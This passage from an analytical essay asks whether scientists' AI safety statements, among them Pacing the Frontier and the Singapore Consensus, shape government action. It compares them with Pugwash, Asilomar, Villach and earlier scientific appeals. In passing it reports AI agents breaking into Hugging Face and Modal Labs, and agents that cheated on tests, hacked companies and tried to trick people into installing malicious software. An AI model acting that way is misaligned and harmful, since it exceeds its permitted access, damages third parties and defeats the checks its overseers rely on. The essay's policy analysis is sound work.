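| Andrew Yao | International Dialogues on AI Safety | Senior adviser to the 2026 report | Steering committee |
| Dawn Song | Extinction statement, Red Lines call, *Pacing the Frontier* | Senior adviser to the 2025 report | Steering committee |
| Dan Hendrycks | Directs the Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement | Informal reviewer of the 2026 report | Contributor |
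| Micah Carroll | *Pacing the Frontier* | Informal reviewer of the 2026 report | None listed |

The statements and assessments also share contributors. Stephen Casper was in the writing group for the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* and then led the writing of the Singapore Consensus with Sören Mindermann, who had been Bengio's scientific adviser on the report. Stephen Clare, one of the report's two lead writers, also contributed to the consensus. Two of the report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are members of the UN Panel.

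The texts also share evidence. The UN Panel cites the *International AI Safety Report* for the "evidence dilemma", and both groups report the same test, in which AI agents beat people on two-hour AI research tasks but did less well on eight-hour ones. The Panel mentions a 1,000% rise in the number of security flaws found each month in Firefox after its developers began using advanced models. Casper and Mindermann cite a rise of "over 1000%" for "some critical software", which is almost certainly the same finding.

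At a meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise, policy specialists saw international forums converging on the same AI risks, partly because the two assessments cover so many of the same issues. Some of that convergence comes from repetition. When a statement, two assessments and a research agenda all warn about loss of control, a government has heard from many scientists, but not from four groups that reached the same conclusion independently.

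The overlap also makes it hard to tell from publication dates which document influenced which. Bengio could develop an idea while working on an assessment and put it in a statement that comes out first. The statement would then appear to have influenced the assessment, even though the idea came from work on the assessment. He could also suggest something to an official in conversation, which would leave no public record.

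The assessments still reflect more than Bengio's opinions. He has to reach agreement with 39 other members of the UN Panel, and the *International AI Safety Report* had more than 100 contributors. Its writers say it does not necessarily represent its chair's views. Bengio probably has more influence over which risks the writers examine than over what they conclude. That would fit the texts, since the assessments cover the same subjects as the statements but express less confidence.

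### What the order of dates can prove

The only firm conclusion we can draw from dates alone is that a statement did not prompt anything that happened before it. This rules out several claims of influence, such as the suggestion that the extinction statement changed the American research plan published a week earlier.

When an official text follows a statement, the order means much less, because statements have become frequent. Between the extinction statement and *Pacing the Frontier*, researchers issued twelve texts of this kind, counting the *Science* paper, the five International Dialogues and both editions of the Singapore Consensus. An official text published on a random day in that period would have come out about 70 days after the latest of them on average, even if no statement had influenced it. The 67 days between the Beijing statement and the interim report are therefore close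 to the average expected by chance.

Statements and official action may also have a common cause. Scientists and officials learn about new models and incidents at about the same time, and statements are often quicker to write than assessments or laws, so a statement will tend to come first even if nobody in government reads it. In spring 2023, ministers were already thinking about ChatGPT and GPT-4. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed people with its ability to find software flaws. It then featured in the UN Panel's report and the Singapore Consensus, both published in July.

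These causes can be hard to separate, as they were in July 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and Modal Labs. *Pacing the Frontier* came out seven days later. According to Axios, Sam Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and he later told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Some signatories also pointed to what they had seen at work. Matthew Rahtz, a research engineer at Google, wrote that even after three years of evaluating AI capabilities, "the recent pace of progress has been a shock".

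The New Jersey congressman Josh Gottheimer also cited both warnings and incidents when he announced his support for *Pacing the Frontier* on 4 August. Earlier searches for official texts naming the statement had missed his press release, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026). It is a clear citation by a member of Congress, though not by the administration that the employees had addressed. Gottheimer began with the speed of AI progress and the serious warnings from the people building AI. He then said the break-ins "make it clear" that the country needs mandatory rules, and gave this as his reason for supporting the employees. Both the warnings and the incidents evidently influenced him, but the press release does not show which mattered more.

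State legislators reasoned similarly a month later. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) cites agents that cheated on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software, and calls this behaviour "a warning shot".

Some patterns of dates would suggest that statements influenced governments, rather than that both were responding to the same events. One would be official action on a statement's request after the statement appeared in a quiet period, with no striking new model or incident. The case would be stronger if similar incidents without a statement produced no such action. Another would be a difference between governments. All of them hear about a major incident, so if only those that researchers had lobbied acted soon afterwards, the incident alone could not explain it. The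 most useful pattern would be a government adding a statement's demand to its drafts only after the statement appeared.

If the statements and government action had a common cause, rather than one leading to the other, officials would already be acting before a statement appeared, and governments would act at similar times whether or not researchers had approached them. The last week of May 2023 fits this pattern better. The American research plan, Sunak's meeting with the company heads and his MPs' campaign for a summit all came before the extinction statement was public.

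Autumn 2025 is the closest thing to a test of whether statements influence governments without a major shock. Researchers and campaigners issued the Red Lines call and the superintelligence statement within about a month of each other, and no government is known to have adopted the prohibitions proposed in either. In 2026, after Mythos and the break-ins, governments issued a testing order in Washington and declarations in New York and Paris within about six months. This suggests that events influence governments more than statements do. The comparison is not entirely fair, though, because prohibitions are much harder to agree on than testing.

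Timing is better evidence of influence when the later document repeats a distinctive idea from the earlier one. The leaders' Call for Control came eight weeks after *Pacing the Frontier* and reused the employees' wording. Without that shared wording, the timing would mean little. The UN Panel's next annual report is due for the May 2027 session of the Global Dialogue. If the Panel's members discuss tools for pacing automated research and credit the employees, that would be good evidence that a statement had shaped an assessment. A report that covered only the break-ins could be explained by the incidents themselves.

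## Earlier scientists' statements and what governments did with them

It is too early to know how governments will finally respond to the AI statements, but the results of scientists' earlier warnings about other dangers are known. Campaigners tend to cite the successes. For example, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels compares the International Dialogues on AI Safety with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from East and West discussed nuclear weapons during the Cold War. He credits Pugwash with influencing several treaties. Gardels edits the magazine of the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the AI dialogue in Venice.

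Two of the five cases here are weak or failed, because successes alone cannot explain why governments listen. Any features the successes share may be just as common among failures. A reader of *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised this problem with selecting Pugwash for its known success.

### Pugwash and the test ban of 1963

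On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell released a manifesto in London on the danger of nuclear war. Its eleven signatories included Albert Einstein, who had died that April. They called on scientists to meet. They also urged governments to settle disputes peacefully and to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not further their aims, but they did not ask for a ban on nuclear tests.

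The scientists first met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in July 1957. On 5 August 1963, eight years after the manifesto, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned all nuclear tests except those underground.

British Pugwash (2025), the organisation's British branch, says that a 1962 meeting and the discussions after it influenced the treaty. At the meeting, American and Soviet scientists developed the idea of "black boxes", sealed instruments that would monitor seismic activity remotely. Seismic instruments detect underground explosions, so this proposal, the most specific from Pugwash, dealt with the part of the ban that governments could not agree on and left out of the treaty. According to Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*, American opponents of a ban had exaggerated how well the Soviets could muffle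 a test by holding it in a huge cavern.

There are also rival explanations for the partial test ban treaty. Khrushchev stopped Soviet tests in 1958 and Eisenhower stopped American tests five months later, which Physics Today counts as a step towards the treaty. Peace and Health Blog's *From the partial test ban treaty to a nuclear weapons free world* (2023) credits Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and anti-nuclear campaigner who carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev. Cousins persuaded Kennedy to give a conciliatory speech in 1963 and wrote part of it. The public was also afraid of radioactive fallout, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev.

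Historians are cautious about how much credit to give Pugwash. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, write that many relevant documents remain classified and that the influence of an informal channel is hard to assess. They think Pugwash arguably changed the climate of opinion and may also have affected policy directly. Matthew Evangelista, in the main scholarly study, emphasises Pugwash's role in the missile treaties of 1972 and 1987 rather than in the test ban.

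A literature review for the funder Open Philanthropy reportedly found relatively strong evidence that Pugwash helped make the 1963 test ban treaty possible. *Pugwash literature review report* (Rubinson, 2019) lists the privacy of the meetings and the organisation's complex structure among the obstacles to research. In 1972 the physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov told the Soviet Academy of Sciences that the test ban had come out of Pugwash proposals, but he was a leading participant in Pugwash and had reason to credit it.

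Pugwash probably did help. The manifesto itself is a weaker case, because its signatories did not request the measure that governments adopted.

### Asilomar and the laboratory rules of 1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared that altered bacteria could escape and spread disease. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues publicly asked other researchers to postpone certain experiments. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research in the United States, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines. The NIH created the committee that October.

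In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume under precautions that matched the estimated risk, and that researchers should hold off on the most dangerous experiments. The NIH committee first met the day after the conference ended and started from the conference's recommendations. The NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976.

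Of the five statements, this is the clearest case of a government acting on what scientists asked for. The scientists had named the agency, the committee and the kind of rules they wanted. The NIH also needed no new law, because it paid for much of the research and could attach conditions to its grants. Because the guidelines relied on those grants, they did not bind private companies.

Historians agree that the scientists shaped the rules but disagree about how much to admire them for it. Critics such as Susan Wright and Sheldon Krimsky point out that the organisers limited the discussion to laboratory safety and set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. That helped scientists keep control of regulation. Many biologists lobbied against stricter laws proposed in Congress in 1977, and none passed. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines within a few years, as experience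 suggested that the dangers were smaller than feared.

### Villach and the climate panel

In October 1985 two UN agencies and an international council of scientific unions brought together climate scientists and other experts, all attending in a personal capacity, in Villach, Austria. The experts predicted that in the first half of the 21st century the world would warm more than at any time in human history. They wanted scientists and policymakers to study possible responses together, and proposed a small task force that could, if necessary, start consideration of a global convention.

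Agrawala (1997), in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, traces what happened next. The sponsors created the task force in July 1986, with six members and no money. Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme, wanted a climate convention and wrote to the American secretary of state to urge action. The American agencies that discussed his letter disagreed with each other:

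- The Energy Department objected that government officials had not prepared the Villach report. It also had a competing assessment of its own.
- The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department were open to a convention, but wanted governments involved in settling the science first.
- The White House thought the evidence too inconclusive to justify expensive policies.

They compromised by proposing that governments set up their own body to assess the science. The World Meteorological Organization adopted the idea in mid-1987, and the resulting Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) first met in November 1988, three years after the Villach conference.

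Some accounts credit the IPCC's creation to a conference in Toronto in June 1988, where participants called for a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. Agrawala rules this out because the decision to create a panel had been made a year earlier. *Creating the IPCC*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, says that the Reagan administration preferred a panel controlled by governments to further strong pronouncements like those from Toronto. The dates weaken the part about Toronto, but the motive may still be right, since Villach had already produced a similar pronouncement. Skodvin, in *Origin and Design*, also thinks that the United States probably wanted more control over the process.

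The Villach scientists gave new advice based on largely familiar findings. Franz (1997), in *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change*, finds that predictions of warming had been roughly consistent since 1981. Thomas Malone, who had led an American report in 1983, told Congress in 1984 that the subject called for "caution not panic". At Villach he said it was time to start work on a convention. He cited the warming effect of gases other than carbon dioxide, but his own report had already included them. Franz suggests that a recent agreement on the ozone layer had made another environmental treaty look achievable. She concludes that people who already wanted action used the Villach findings to strengthen their case.

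Governments therefore acted on Villach only in part. The scientists had raised the possibility of a convention, but governments agreed only to an assessment, which allowed the White House to put off a decision by calling for more study. However, Jean Ripert, who later chaired the negotiations for a climate convention, told Agrawala that the assessment panel had educated officials and made them more willing to negotiate. Governments signed the convention in 1992.

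A government that commissions an assessment of AI may likewise be postponing a decision, preparing for one, or both.

### The warning of 1992 and the weapons letter of 2015

In November 1992, about 1,700 scientists, including more than 100 Nobel laureates, signed the *World Scientists' Warning to Humanity*, written by the physicist Henry Kendall. The signatories wanted people to bring environmental damage under control, manage resources better, stabilise the population, reduce poverty and secure equality for women. They addressed everyone and did not say which agency should act first.

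Historians do not commonly credit the warning with any government measure. Nations promised to avoid dangerous climate change at the Rio summit, according to *International Cooperation*, from the American Institute of Physics. The warning came five months later, so it could not have prompted that promise. The institute describes the 1997 Kyoto agreement as a modest first attempt with a "wholly insufficient" outcome. In 2017 more than 15,000 scientists signed a second warning, which found that the ozone layer was the only problem on which the world had made enough progress. Governments had agreed the main ozone treaty in 1987, five years before the first warning.

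The Future of Life Institute's July 2015 letter on autonomous weapons was much more precise. It called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control", and thousands of researchers in AI and robotics signed it, including Stuart Russell, Demis Hassabis and Yann LeCun. Governments already had a suitable forum, because parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had begun discussing the subject in Geneva in 2014. The parties set up a formal group of experts, which first met in 2017, and agreed on guiding principles in 2019.

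More than eleven years after the letter, there is no ban. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the convention's 128 member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate one at their review conference in November 2026, and settled for more talks. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia weakened the text, which leaves open whether any future measures will be legally binding. Halfway through the conference, the campaign had counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But members decide by consensus, so a few states can block an agreement.

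The letter did not start the talks, though it may have publicized them and helped to keep them going. The states with the most to give up have refused its central request.

### Epistemic communities and their critics

The political scientist Peter Haas developed the best-known theory of how experts influence governments. His *Introduction* (Haas, 1992) defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical policy aim.

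According to the theory, officials who face an unfamiliar technical problem may not know what their country's interests are, so they turn to experts. The experts' interpretation of the problem affects which options officials consider. If some of the experts take posts in ministries and international organisations, their influence can continue after the uncertainty has passed.

Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, credits an American epistemic community with a key role in developing the idea of nuclear arms control. *Analysing the IPCC as actors activities and forms of authority* cites several scholars who regard the IPCC as the work of an epistemic community.

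Historians who have studied the decisions closely often find that governments acted when doing so already suited their interests. The American debate after Villach supports this finding. The White House opposed costly measures, the Energy Department wanted to promote its own assessment, and the compromise suited both. Tolba's agency had called for a climate convention in a 1985 planning document, so he did not need to be persuaded at Villach either.

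This objection is useful only if there is evidence of what officials wanted before they heard from the experts. Otherwise a historian can infer an interest that would explain any decision and conclude that the experts made no difference. But Haas claims that experts can change what a government thinks its interests are.

Each of the two accounts fits some of the other cases. Haas's account fits Asilomar well, since NIH officials could not have judged the hazards without biologists, who then sat on the committee that wrote the rules. But the NIH also wanted the research to continue, so the scientists' advice suited its interests. In 1963 both superpowers gave up the tests that spread fallout but kept underground tests, which they could still use to develop weapons. The objection explains those terms better than Haas's account does, though years of contact between scientists may have helped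 each side see restraint as in its interest.

Both accounts predict the failure of the 1992 warning. Its signatories came from many fields, and their demands were too varied to count as a common policy aim.

The weapons letter is the hardest case for Haas's theory to explain. Its signatories had relevant expertise and agreed on what to request, and officials had more than ten years to learn from them. Haas concedes that the distribution of power between states limits what experts can achieve. That makes his theory more realistic but harder to test, because someone can always attribute a failure to power and a success to knowledge.

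Haas recommends comparing countries where experts were active with countries where they were not, but few researchers seem to have done so. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most of the research focused on scientists and on single cases.

### Four conditions

The cases can also be compared on four conditions that might help a statement succeed.

| Case | Specific request | Body able to adopt it | Scientists with official access | Low cost to powerful states | Result |
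|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell-Einstein and Pugwash | Not in 1955; yes by 1962 | Yes, the nuclear powers' own talks | Yes | Partly; underground tests continued | Partial test ban after 8 years |
| Asilomar | Yes | Yes, the NIH | Yes | Yes | Guidelines after 16 months |
| Villach | Partly | Yes, the UN agencies | Yes | Yes for an assessment, no for emission cuts | Assessment panel after 3 years |
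| Warning of 1992 | No | No | Little as a group | No | No measure commonly credited to it |
| Weapons letter of 2015 | Yes | Yes, but only by consensus | Some | No | No mandate for a ban after 11 years |

The successes differ from the failures most clearly in how little governments had to sacrifice. The weapons letter met the other conditions at least partly and still failed. In 1963 and 1988, governments adopted the less demanding part of what scientists wanted and left the rest for later.

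The AI statements meet these conditions to very different degrees. The extinction statement had well-connected signatories, and endorsing it required nothing of governments, but it contained no measure to adopt. The pause letter's request was precise, but a pause would have been expensive and no existing body could have enforced it. The Red Lines call most resembles the weapons letter, because it depends on agreement between states and the most powerful state has refused.

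*Pacing the Frontier* comes closest to the successful cases. Its signatories want one government to support work on tools, their employers are in regular contact with that government, and the work would cost little compared with a slowdown. An important difference from Asilomar is that the NIH could regulate biologists through their grants, whereas private investors fund most frontier AI, so Washington would need a law or the companies' cooperation to get the tools used.

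Meeting all four conditions may not be enough. Funding agencies could adopt the priorities in the Singapore Consensus at little cost, and government staff helped write it, but no grant is known to have resulted.

Five cases cannot establish much more than this. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, and five cases cover at most five. A measure can also seem undemanding in hindsight because governments accepted it. In 1985 an American official might have thought that even a panel on climate change was a major concession, because it could lead to a treaty. All five statements are also famous, including the failures, so the sample leaves out the many forgotten appeals.

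The older cases suggest that four months is too soon to call a statement a failure. *Pacing the Frontier* was that old in early December 2026. At the same point after Villach, the sponsors had not yet set up even their six-member task force.
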